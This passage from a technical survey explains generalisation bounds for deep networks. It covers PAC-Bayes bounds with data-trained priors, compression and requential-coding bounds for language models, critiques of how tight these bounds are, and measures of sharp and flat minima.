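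A simpler method is to split the data, using one part to train the centre of the prior and the other to evaluate the bound. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the resulting bound, which is the usual one with n replaced by the number of examples in the evaluation part and the training error measured only on those examples. Q can still depend on all the data.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used ordinary training to set the prior's centre, on 50% of MNIST and on 50% or 70% of CIFAR-10. They then initialised Q at the prior and trained it to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. The table lists the runs with the lowest bounds.

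| Task and network | Centre of the prior | Test error at that centre | Test error of Q | KL divergence per example | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | random | 87.9% | 9.2% | 0.138 | 31.6% |
| MNIST, fully connected | trained on 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0010 | 2.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | random | 94.8% | 5.1% | 0.104 | 21.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | trained on 50% | 1.04% | 1.04% | 0.0001 | 1.55% |
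| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | trained on 50% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 0.0007 | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | trained on 70% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 0.0003 | 16.7% |

The CIFAR-10 network has about 13 million weights, and the bound is within two percentage points of its measured error. The bounds were also useful for choosing between models, because smaller bounds correlated with lower test errors in more than 600 runs with different training settings on a tenth of MNIST. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* reports consistently tight bounds on six classification datasets.

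### A held-out test in disguise

PAC-Bayes may contribute little to the tightness of these bounds. In the last row of the table, the centre of the prior had a test error of 14.9% before the posterior was trained, and Q improved on it by only about 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all the learning took place on the first 35,000 examples, and the other 15,000 served mostly as held-out data for checking the result.

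An ordinary held-out test would have given a tighter bound. If the prior's central network also misclassifies 14.9% of the 15,000 remaining examples, a standard test bound with δ = 0.025 limits its test error to about 15.7%, compared with 16.7% for the PAC-Bayes bound. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for fourteen published results from the data-splitting experiments, and the test bound was tighter in thirteen of them.

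The bound was looser when the posterior learned something substantial. For a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network with a prior trained on half the data, one training objective lowered the error from 25.2% to 23.1% but gave a bound of 37.3%. Another objective left the posterior close to the prior and gave an error of 25.4% and a bound of 29.0%.

In principle, PAC-Bayes can do much better than a test of the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example with two predictors and 500 examples. One predictor makes no mistakes on the examples, the other is wrong half the time, and the prior gives them equal probability. The prior's average error is 25%, yet a standard PAC-Bayes bound guarantees an error of at most 6.2% for a posterior that strongly favours the better predictor. The objection is also weak against Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bounds. The training data influenced only the single variance λ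 of their prior, not its centre, and the union bound that accounts for this loosened their bounds only slightly.

However, Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for both kinds of prior and most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, the best value over all choices of Q depends only on how training error is distributed among predictors drawn from the prior. The architecture and the number of weights affect this value only through that distribution. If random labels produced the same distribution of training errors as true labels, the best bound would be the same for both.

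A tight bound therefore requires a prior that gives enough probability to good predictors. Guaranteeing an error of 1.5% from 60,000 examples with one standard bound (δ = 0.035) requires the prior to put at least 5 × 10⁻¹² of its probability on predictors with a training error of 1.65% or less. A prior that assigns every MNIST label independently at random gives such predictors a probability below 10^(−50,000). Even a prior that sorts the images into 20 groups, each containing a single digit, and then labels each group at random gives them a probability of only 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

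This result may explain why Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the KL divergence was generally smaller in deeper networks, even though it sums over more weights. They suggested that weight updates are smaller in higher dimensions. Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggest instead that larger networks already performed better after the prior was trained, so there was less to gain by moving Q away from the prior.

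How well a PAC-Bayes bound explains generalisation therefore depends on its prior. If the prior is centred on weights trained on half the data, the bound shows that this training generalised but not why. A prior centred on random weights explains more, because its good predictors depend on the labels almost not at all, but it gives much looser bounds. A prior that favours compressible networks needs no training data and has given tighter bounds.

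### From the randomised network to the deployed one

People normally deploy one fixed network, but the theorem bounds only the average error of networks drawn from Q. Some of these networks can be much worse than average, possibly including the one at the centre of Q. If the average test error is at most 16.1%, Markov's inequality implies only that no more than half of the networks drawn from Q have errors above 32.2%. The error of a majority vote over draws from Q is also at most twice the average error, because the vote can be wrong only on inputs where at least half the draws are wrong.

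In experiments, the fixed network usually does at least as well as the randomised one. In the MNIST runs with a random prior, the convolutional network at the centre of Q had a test error of 2.6%, half that of the randomised network. With a trained prior, the two errors were almost identical. However, the PAC-Bayes bound does not guarantee these results, which were measured on held-out data.

Derandomisation proofs extend the guarantee to the fixed network. The margin argument of Neyshabur and colleagues is one example, but it reintroduces the product of spectral norms, which makes the bound vacuous again.

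Banerjee and colleagues avoid the product by considering one input at a time. For a given input, some ReLU units are active and the others output zero, so the network acts as a chain of matrix multiplications through the active units. This is a smooth function of the weights, and they can compare the fixed and noisy versions layer by layer. Noise can also switch units on or off, which they cover by requiring an extra margin. Leaving out constants and some details, their bound adds to the share of training examples with small margins the term

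(1/2n) × ( Σⱼ ln max(σ²Hⱼⱼ, 1) + ‖w − w₀‖²/σ² )

and a further term that shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. Here w₀ is the centre of the prior, σ² is its variance, and Hⱼⱼ is the curvature of the loss along weight j. Only weights with a curvature above 1/σ² contribute to the sum. A smaller σ removes more of them but makes the distance term larger. The bound does apply to the deployed network, though Banerjee and colleagues did not try to make it tight.

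One can also apply the method of *Bound to Disagree*, with the randomised network as the surrogate, which needs no margin argument.

### Different weights, same function

The KL divergence compares distributions over weights, but many settings of the weights compute the same function and so have the same test error. For example, reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's predictions. A posterior concentrated around one ordering still has a large KL divergence from a prior that spreads its probability over all of them.

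In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy already considered replacing Q with an equal mixture of copies of Q that differ only in the order of the hidden units. The mixture makes the same predictions as Q, and its KL divergence from a prior that treats all orderings alike is never larger than Q's. The reduction is at most the logarithm of the number of orderings, which for 600 hidden units is ln(600!), or about 3,240 nats. This is large compared with the divergences in their table, but they found no practical way to compute the reduction. They instead centred the prior on the random initial weights, which already single out one ordering. This gave much better bounds than centring it on zero.

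Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, separate the two parts of the divergence exactly. Let Q̄ and P̄ be the distributions over functions that result from drawing weights from Q and P. Then

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q̄‖P̄) + (average over functions f drawn from Q̄ of KL( Q(·|f)‖P(·|f) ))

where Q(·|f) is the distribution Q restricted to the weights that compute f. The last term depends on how Q chooses among equivalent weights and has no effect on training or test error. (Honavar and colleagues call its negative "PAC-Bayes Z-information".)

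Suppose the prior is uniform over 1,000 settings of the weights, of which 100 compute the same function. A posterior that always picks one particular setting from these 100 has a KL divergence from the prior of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Choosing the function accounts for ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and choosing among the equivalent settings accounts for the other 4.6. A posterior that spreads evenly over all 100 settings makes the same predictions and has a divergence of only 2.3 nats. Honavar and colleagues show that, in general, KL(Q̄‖P̄) is the smallest divergence of any posterior with the same distribution over functions. A posterior reaches this minimum by dividing each function's probability among the weight settings that compute it in the same proportions as the prior.

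The ordinary bound is therefore valid but can be unnecessarily loose. Removing the excess for a real network would require knowing the total prior probability of all the weights that compute a given function, and nobody has a practical way to calculate this. The excess comes from the choice of posterior, not from PAC-Bayes itself. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that the best posterior reweights the prior according to training error alone. Weights that compute the same function have the same training error, so this posterior divides its probability among them exactly as the prior does, and the excess is zero. A Gaussian around one trained network cannot divide its probability this way, because it leaves out almost all of the equivalent weights elsewhere in weight space.

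## Bounds from how far a network can be compressed

The prior-weighted bound guarantees a limit on the test error of a trained network that can be compressed enough. If a code fixed before training describes the network in b bits, the generalisation gap after training on n examples is at most about √(b ln 2 / 2n). The description must be very short for this limit to be useful, so most progress has come from finding shorter codes.

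### From a file size to a guarantee

Wilson's calculation has four steps: train a network with any optimiser, measure its training error, measure the size of the stored file, and put both numbers into the bound. Ordinary files need a small correction because the bound requires a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. For a file of C bits, this raises the code length from C ln 2 nats to at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. For 30,000 bits, the correction adds at most 21 nats to about 20,800.

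The file can leave out anything that does not depend on the training data, such as the architecture, the training program and the seed of the random number generator. Even so, it is hard to make the file small enough. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 25.6 million weights, which take up 102 megabytes at 32 bits each. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 50 percentage points would require a file of at most about 115 kilobytes. Guaranteeing 10 points would require 4.6 kilobytes, a 22,000-fold compression. Rounding the weights more coarsely cannot achieve either size, since even one bit per weight takes 3.2 megabytes.

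### Shrinking image networks

In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied how much small amounts of noise inside a network change its output, and used this to put an upper limit on how many bits a compressed version needs. If the noise has little effect, the fine details of the weights do not matter, and the compressed version can discard them.

In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues reported non-vacuous compression bounds at ImageNet scale. They shortened each network's description by removing weights and storing the rest at lower precision. Their guarantee covers a compressed network with some randomness in its weights, not the original trained network.

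Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained tighter bounds in 2022 by changing what the network learns. Instead of adjusting all p weights separately, training adjusts a list z of d numbers, with d much smaller than p, and computes the weights as

w = w₀ + Az

Here w₀ is the list of random initial weights and A is a fixed random matrix with p rows and d columns. A seed reproduces both, so the file only has to contain z. Lotfi and colleagues also rounded the entries of z to a few values and gave the most common values shorter codewords. If z has 10,000 entries at an average of 3 bits each, the file has 30,000 bits, however many weights the network has. The limit on the gap is then 9 percentage points for ImageNet and 46 for CIFAR-10.

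A network confined in this way usually fits its training data less well, and the bound includes its training error. A longer z lowers the training error but makes the file larger, so the best bound comes from balancing the two.

### Counting documents, then tokens

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Language models pose two problems for the prior-weighted bound. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, and the loss has no upper limit, because the model may give the actual next token a probability close to zero.

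*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) solved the first problem by treating each document as a single example. It solved the second by smoothing the predictions, mixing them with a small share α of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of V tokens, every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss cannot exceed ln(V/α).

Counting each document as one example makes the number of examples small. Suppose a model has a billion weights of 4 bits each and trains on 20 billion tokens from 5 million documents. Its code length is 2.8 billion nats, and the limit on the gap is about 17 times the whole range of the loss. Lowering the limit to the range itself, where the bound only just stops being vacuous, would take a further 277-fold compression. Lotfi and colleagues used SubLoRA, which keeps most of the network fixed and trains small added matrices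 whose entries are confined to a random subspace like the one above. This compresses the model more than 100-fold, which *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes as "so severe that it cripples model performance".

Later in 2024, Lotfi and colleagues published a bound that counts each token as a data point. In the example, this raises the number of data points from 5 million to 20 billion and lowers the limit on the gap to about a quarter of the range of the loss. Models with billions of weights now had non-vacuous bounds without such drastic compression, but these bounds limited a different quantity from the earlier ones.

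### What a token-level bound covers

Finzi and colleagues use the same quantity. At each of the D positions in the training text, keep the preceding tokens exactly as they are and imagine drawing the next token again from the distribution of natural text. The per-token risk is the expected loss on the redrawn token, averaged over all positions:

(1/D) Σₖ E[ loss on token k | the tokens before it ]

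For example, a training document might contain "She ordered a cup of", followed by "tea". The bound limits the expected loss over all the tokens that could have followed those words. It does not cover a sentence that begins differently. Finzi and colleagues expect good predictions in the training contexts to carry over to new text, but they acknowledge that nobody fully understands this step.

Keeping the contexts fixed allows a proof that doesn't assume the tokens are independent. For a model chosen in advance, the expected loss minus the actual loss at each position has mean zero, given all the earlier tokens. The running total of these differences is a martingale, and the average difference stays close to zero, much as Hoeffding's inequality guarantees for independent examples. The 2024 token bound relied on Azuma's inequality, which allows for a loss that varies over its full range Δ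 at every token.

Real losses vary much less than that, and averages of less variable quantities are more predictable. Finzi and colleagues therefore proved an inequality with a variance term. Write L for the model's code length in nats and C for the complexity per token, which is L/D plus a negligible term for the chance of failure. Then

per-token risk − training loss ≤ ΔC + Σ√C

where Σ measures how much the loss varies. Azuma's inequality gives Δ√(C/2). If C is 0.1, the factor in front of the large number Δ falls from 0.22 to 0.1, and the advantage grows as C gets smaller. The slower-shrinking √C now multiplies only Σ.

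The true variance depends on the unknown distribution of text, so Finzi and colleagues replace it with a quantity they can calculate. At each position, they compare the model's actual loss with the average loss it would have if the next token were drawn from its own predictions. If the model assigns two continuations a probability of 50% each, its loss is 0.69 nats whichever one occurs. That equals the average, so the position adds no variation. Σ is at most twice the root-mean-square of these differences, and the exact formula gives values about five times smaller than that.

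### The terms of the bound

The full theorem covers a model with N weights, rounded to b bits each and with smoothed predictions:

per-token risk ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

The training loss here is the original model's, and the quantisation gap is the increase in that loss caused by rounding the weights. C is approximately (N/D) × b ln 2. For a fixed amount of computation, a language model reaches the lowest loss with about 20 training tokens per weight, a ratio known as compute-optimal. For models trained at this ratio, N/D is about 1/20 at every size, so C depends only on b, the number of bits per weight.

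Finzi and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per weight, and round C to 1/9.

| Term | Source | Size in nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | length of the model's description | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | variation of the loss, with Σ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | smoothing of the predictions | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap | rounding of the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

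The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 7, and 3.8 nats means 1 in 45. Uniform guessing gives 1 in 50,000, or about 11 nats. The bound is far from vacuous, but the gap it allows is almost as large as the training loss.

### Larger language models

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They chose versions trained on about 20 tokens per weight and rounded the weights to 4 bits. They excluded the largest model because it did not work properly after rounding. For the other models, the bound fell along with the training loss as model size increased.

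At 4 bits per weight, C ln V and the smoothing term add up to about 2 nats at every model size, so the improvement came from decreases in the training loss, the quantisation gap and Σ. Σ followed the curve 0.27 + 8337 N^(−0.54), which gives about 0.75 for 70 million weights and 0.31 for 7 billion.

The large terms would shrink too if bigger models needed fewer bits per weight, and Finzi and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. One is the curvature of the loss. Rounding does little harm in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and they found that the curvature of trained models is concentrated in few enough directions for larger models to be easier to round. (Singular learning theory makes the link between compressibility and such degenerate landscapes more precise.)

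The other reason comes from prequential coding, a way of sending a dataset to someone who has an identical copy of the untrained model. Sending each piece of text takes as many nats as the model's current loss on it, and both copies then train on that piece. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. Subtracting the nats needed to send the text using the final model therefore gives an estimate of the information in the weights. This estimate equals the area between the training loss curve and its final level. For Pythia, it grew only as about the square root of the number of weights. It was still larger than 4 bits per weight for the models tested, but should fall below that at around 20 to 30 billion weights.

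The estimate suggests that large models are simple, but it is not a valid code because the subtraction leaves no message from which a receiver could rebuild the model.

### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a valid code that is usually far shorter than a prequential code. Prequential coding is wasteful because it transmits the exact training text, including unpredictable details from which the model learns nothing. In requential coding, the model trains on text it generates itself, and the code transmits only the information needed to select that text.

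1. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network, the student. They also share the training rule and the seed of a random number generator.
2. The sender has a second network, the teacher, which trains on real data. The receiver never gets it.
3. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text. Thanks to the shared seed, both sides can produce the same candidates.
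4. The sender selects one candidate by a random rule that favours text more likely under the teacher than under the student. The rule makes the selected batch follow the teacher's distribution, as if the teacher had generated it.
5. The sender transmits the number of that candidate, and both copies of the student train on it, so they stay identical.

If Q is the teacher's distribution over batches and P is the student's, the number takes about KL(Q‖P) bits on average. The overhead is at most 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits per batch, which is negligible for large batches. The total code length for the final student is the sum of these bits over all training steps. It does not depend on the number of weights, and the randomness of the text adds almost nothing to it because that randomness comes from the shared generator.

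Suppose the student gives two words a probability of 50% each, while the teacher gives them 75% and 25%. Prequential coding transmits a particular word using the student's probabilities, which takes 1 bit. Requential coding takes about 0.19 bits per word, which is the divergence between teacher and student. A batch of 500,000 such words would need 500,000 bits with prequential coding and about 94,000 with requential coding. If the teacher agreed with the student, prequential coding would still need 500,000 bits, while requential coding would need almost none.

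Nobody could send a real model like this, because the sender would have to search through roughly 2^KL candidates for each batch. Qiu and colleagues instead draw each batch directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. This works because a generalisation bound needs only a valid code of known length, even if finding the codeword is impractical. The actual message length varies randomly, but they estimate that for a language model with 100 million weights the variation is below 1% of the total with 99% probability.

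They also shorten the code by choosing better teachers. One technique averages the teacher's weights over recent training steps, so the student does not have to follow the teacher's random fluctuations. Another occasionally resets the teacher to a copy of the student and trains it on real data until its loss matches the old teacher's. The new teacher's predictions usually differ less from the student's than the old teacher's did.

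### How short the codes are

Requential codes for compute-optimal language models use about 1 bit per weight. In the bound of Finzi and colleagues, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, reducing the code length from 4 bits per weight to 1 lowers C ln V from 1.5 to 0.38 nats and the smoothing term from 0.53 to 0.26.

Qiu and colleagues compared their requential bound with an idealised version of the earlier method, in which rounding the weights to 4 bits doesn't affect accuracy. Real rounding lowers accuracy somewhat, so the comparison favours the earlier method. The requential bound was still lower at 20 tokens per weight. When the amount of data was fixed, the idealised 4-bit bound was competitive only for small models, because the length of its code grows in proportion to the number of weights.

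The requential bound instead improved with size. For networks trained on 2 billion characters of web text, processed one character at a time, it fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the network grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. At 20 training characters per weight, the gap for the largest network was guaranteed to be at most 0.26 nats. For scale, guessing uniformly among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.6 nats.

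In the compute-optimal runs, which went up to about a billion weights, bits per weight fell as a power of model size once the smallest models were excluded. If the trend continues, the bound on the generalisation gap goes to zero as models grow. This extrapolates from a fit to five model sizes per dataset, but unlike the earlier prequential estimate, it uses an actual code at each size.

The code length also depends on what there is to learn. At the same loss, larger networks had shorter codes than smaller ones. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass. After that, the code grew faster than the training loss fell, consistent with the expected gradual overfitting.

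The guarantee covers only the student, which learned from the teacher's samples. One could distil a conventionally trained network into a student, but the guarantee would not cover the original network. The code is also longer than necessary, because it includes things the student learned early in training and later forgot. The bound is still token-level, so it covers new continuations of the training contexts but not new contexts.

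### Prompts as short descriptions

One can also leave a language model unchanged and learn only a prompt for it. Only the prompt then has to be described, and the probability that a language model gives to its wording can serve as the prior. In 2023, Victor Akinwande and colleagues used this idea to get bounds within a few percentage points of the test error for image classification, where labelled data are plentiful.

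Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied a compression bound to prompts that had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech, using at most 160 examples. They searched for prompts that minimised the bound, and conditioned the prior on a sentence describing the task. The search found "Is this hate speech?", which has a code length of 17 nats, a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8%. A long, detailed prompt optimised for accuracy alone had a code length of 83 nats and a vacuous bound of 163%, and its test error was slightly higher, at 14.1%.

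A bound of 46.8% is weak for a yes-or-no question. It also treats the language model's abilities as given, so it explains only why choosing the prompt did not lead to overfitting.

### Whether compression explains generalisation

Wilson argues that such bounds already explain the success of overparameterised networks. In his view, a model class that can fit noise is harmless as long as the learner prefers simple functions within it. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard restriction on what the model can represent. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. It can fit pure noise, but when the data follow a simple curve, it uses mostly the low powers. Large neural networks also fit the data well and compress to small files, and by a decades-old theorem, these two facts together give a bound on their error on new data.

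This argument accounts for the random-label experiments, which the class-wide measures could not explain. Anyone with the images can recover the labels from a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes. For almost every random labelling, the network's description must therefore be at least about 166,000 bits long, which makes the bound on the gap at least 107%. Correct labels have regularities, so a network that fits them can have a much shorter description, even with the same architecture.

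The argument does not explain why gradient descent finds networks that compress well. Finzi and colleagues concede that their own work has this gap. They use the training curve to show that a language model contains little information, but they do not explain why the curve has that shape.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, make a more specific objection to the 2022 bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, who considered them tight enough to propose as an explanation of generalisation. Zhang and Louis computed each part of the bound separately for MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets of different sizes. The compressed network's training error was large and rose towards the test error as the training set grew, while the KL divergence, which measures complexity, stayed almost flat on both datasets. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because it includes this large training error, and that its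 complexity term does not reflect how much more there is to learn from more data.

A bound with a flat complexity term is still valid and can still be useful, because dividing the term by n gives a smaller penalty for larger training sets. But one would expect a rising training error and a nearly constant complexity from a small model with a fixed capacity. The bound explains in almost classical terms why the compressed network generalises. It does not explain why the original network fits its training data nearly perfectly and has a substantial generalisation gap.

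*Bound to Disagree* found an extreme case of the same problem when it used SubLoRA on a CIFAR-10 network already trained on half of the data. The settings with the best bound produced a file of about 30 bytes, and the network improved only marginally, if at all, after the initial training. The remaining examples served mostly as a held-out test, as with PAC-Bayes priors trained on part of the data.

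The objection is weaker against requential codes. The student's loss stays close to the teacher's, and the code grows when there is more to learn. For the same number of tokens, Qiu and colleagues measured the longest codes for text, shorter ones for images and very short ones for random strings.

### Guarantees for the unmodified network

Compression bounds apply to a compressed, smoothed or distilled model, not to the original network. *Bound to Disagree* derives a bound for the original network from a surrogate model that has its own error bound, but this requires extra unlabelled examples to measure how often the two models' predictions disagree. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments hold out a fifth of the training data for this. The table gives the resulting upper bounds on the original networks' error.

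| How the surrogate gets its guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compression with SubLoRA | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Training on a small, selected set of examples | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Measured test error of the original network | 0.5% | 5.8% |

In the compression row for CIFAR-10, the bound on the surrogate's own error is 20.2%, and its possible disagreement with the original network adds the other 15 points. The tightest result comes from a surrogate whose error is bounded by an ordinary held-out test. With labels for the roughly 9,000 extra CIFAR-10 images, one could test the original network directly and bound its error at about 7.4%. The method is therefore most useful where unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are expensive.

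Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, also rely on held-out data. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. With both networks fixed, the only remaining choice is a pool of P features out of m. The possible pools form a finite class with a complexity of at most P ln(em/P) nats. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, the bound became non-vacuous with about 50,000 held-out samples. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the language model would give a tighter bound, but prefer theirs because it connects generalisation to the structure of the activations. Their analysis starts only after training has finished, so it cannot explain what training achieved.

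*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) presents a bound that needs neither a surrogate nor held-out data. The bound is the training error plus a penalty calculated from the number of training examples in each of 200 regions of the input space. It assumes independent examples, a bounded loss and regions that do not depend on the training set. For 30 networks trained on ImageNet, the bounds on the error were all below 56%. ResNet-50 had a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 23.9% and a bound of 49.8% with randomly placed regions. Using ImageNet's validation images to place the regions lowered the bound to 39.6%.

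However, the penalty depends only on the inputs, so with the random regions it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. The random-label experiments show that this cannot be right for networks trained on the same examples. Inception V3 had a training error of 4.8% on randomly labelled ImageNet images, so with about the same penalty, the bound would wrongly guarantee a test error of at most about 41%.

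The flawed step in the proof holds the trained network fixed and treats the training examples as fresh, independent draws. This is valid only if the network was chosen without using those examples, in which case Hoeffding's inequality gives a penalty of only about 0.1 percentage points.

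## Flat and sharp minima, and the trouble with defining them

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima do better on new data. But the usual measures of flatness can give very different values for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Other measures avoid this problem, but on modern networks they do not consistently correlate with test error.

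### Fewer digits

The idea that flat minima generalise well comes from the minimum description length principle, under which the best model needs the fewest bits in total to describe its weights and its errors on the training data. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied this principle to neural networks in 1993, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. A year later, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that weights at a flat minimum need fewer digits to specify.

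Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If it can move by 0.1 in either direction without harm, we only need to specify which of 10 intervals it lies in, which takes 3.3 bits. If it can move by only 0.001, there are 1,000 intervals, and the description takes 10 bits.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber fix a tolerable training error and draw a box around the trained weights. Any combination of weights inside the box keeps the training error within that limit. If Δwᵢ is half the width of the box along weight i, describing the weights takes about −Σ log₂ Δwᵢ bits. Their algorithm minimises the training error plus a multiple of this number of bits.

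They tested it on a two-class problem with 200 noisy training points, where no classifier can get below 9.27% error. In ten runs, ordinary training ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above this limit, while the new algorithm ended at most 0.25 points above it. The new algorithm also effectively switched off all but one of the hidden units.

### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues applied the idea to larger networks in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). Practitioners had noticed that networks trained on large batches often do worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training set. The networks fitted the training data about equally well with either batch size.

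They then searched a small box around the trained weights for the highest training loss. Each weight wᵢ could move by up to 0.001(|wᵢ| + 1). Their sharpness measure is the rise in loss, divided by one plus the original loss and multiplied by 100.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
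| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

In all six cases, the large-batch networks were sharper and less accurate, but a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose 167-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

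Keskar and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and the noise can push the weights out of a narrow valley but not a wide one. The noise is also stronger in directions where the loss curves more. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) finds that within a fully connected layer, the variance of the noise grows roughly as a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2.

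Batch size also changes the number of updates. One pass through CIFAR-10 takes about 195 updates with batches of 256, but only ten with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) examined this effect, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments in which adjusting the number of updates removed the accuracy gap. Other researchers trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, building up to it gradually at the start of training. Keskar and colleagues found that data augmentation and adversarial training narrowed the gap even though the networks still ended at relatively sharp minima.

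### Four measures of sharpness

At a minimum, the gradient is zero, so the Hessian H determines how the loss rises nearby. A small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Researchers commonly use four measures:

- The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the steepest direction.
- The trace of H is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.
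- The average rise is the expected increase in loss after adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ to every weight. For small ρ, it is about (ρ²/2) × trace.
- The worst rise is the largest increase in loss anywhere within a distance ρ. For small ρ, it is about (ρ²/2) × λmax.

The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian can rank two minima differently. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights. At one minimum, the curvature is 100 in one direction and zero in all others. At another, it is 1 in every direction. The first minimum is sharper by the largest eigenvalue (100 against 1), but the second is sharper by the trace (1,000 against 100).

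The average and worst rise in loss can be measured without computing the Hessian, even for networks that have not quite reached a minimum. For those networks, the gradient adds about ρ times its length to the worst rise but cancels out of the average. Before training converges, the worst rise therefore reflects the slope of the loss as well as its curvature.

### The same function, flat or sharp

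Dinh et al. (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that almost any minimum of a ReLU network can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes. This is done by multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant.

Take a network with two weights that outputs w₁w₂x, and a single training example with input 1 and label 1. The loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. Every point with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum, and the network outputs x at all of them. The Hessian at such a point is

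H = [ w₂²  1 ; 1  w₁² ]

with eigenvalues 0 and w₁² + w₂². At (1, 1), the trace is 2. At (10, 0.1), it is 100.01. Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the loss to 0.005 from the first point and to 0.5 from the second. The two networks make identical predictions on every input, so their test errors are the same.

The eigenvalue of 0 corresponds to the direction along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues more generally that such flat directions come partly from how weights represent a function, not from the function itself.

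In real ReLU networks, rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace arbitrarily large, and in deep networks it can do this to many eigenvalues at once. Rescaling can also inflate the largest increase in loss within a fixed radius of the minimum. If we shrink the first layer until all its weights fit within the radius and enlarge the next layer to compensate, a perturbation within the radius can set the first layer to zero. The output is then constant and the loss is high.

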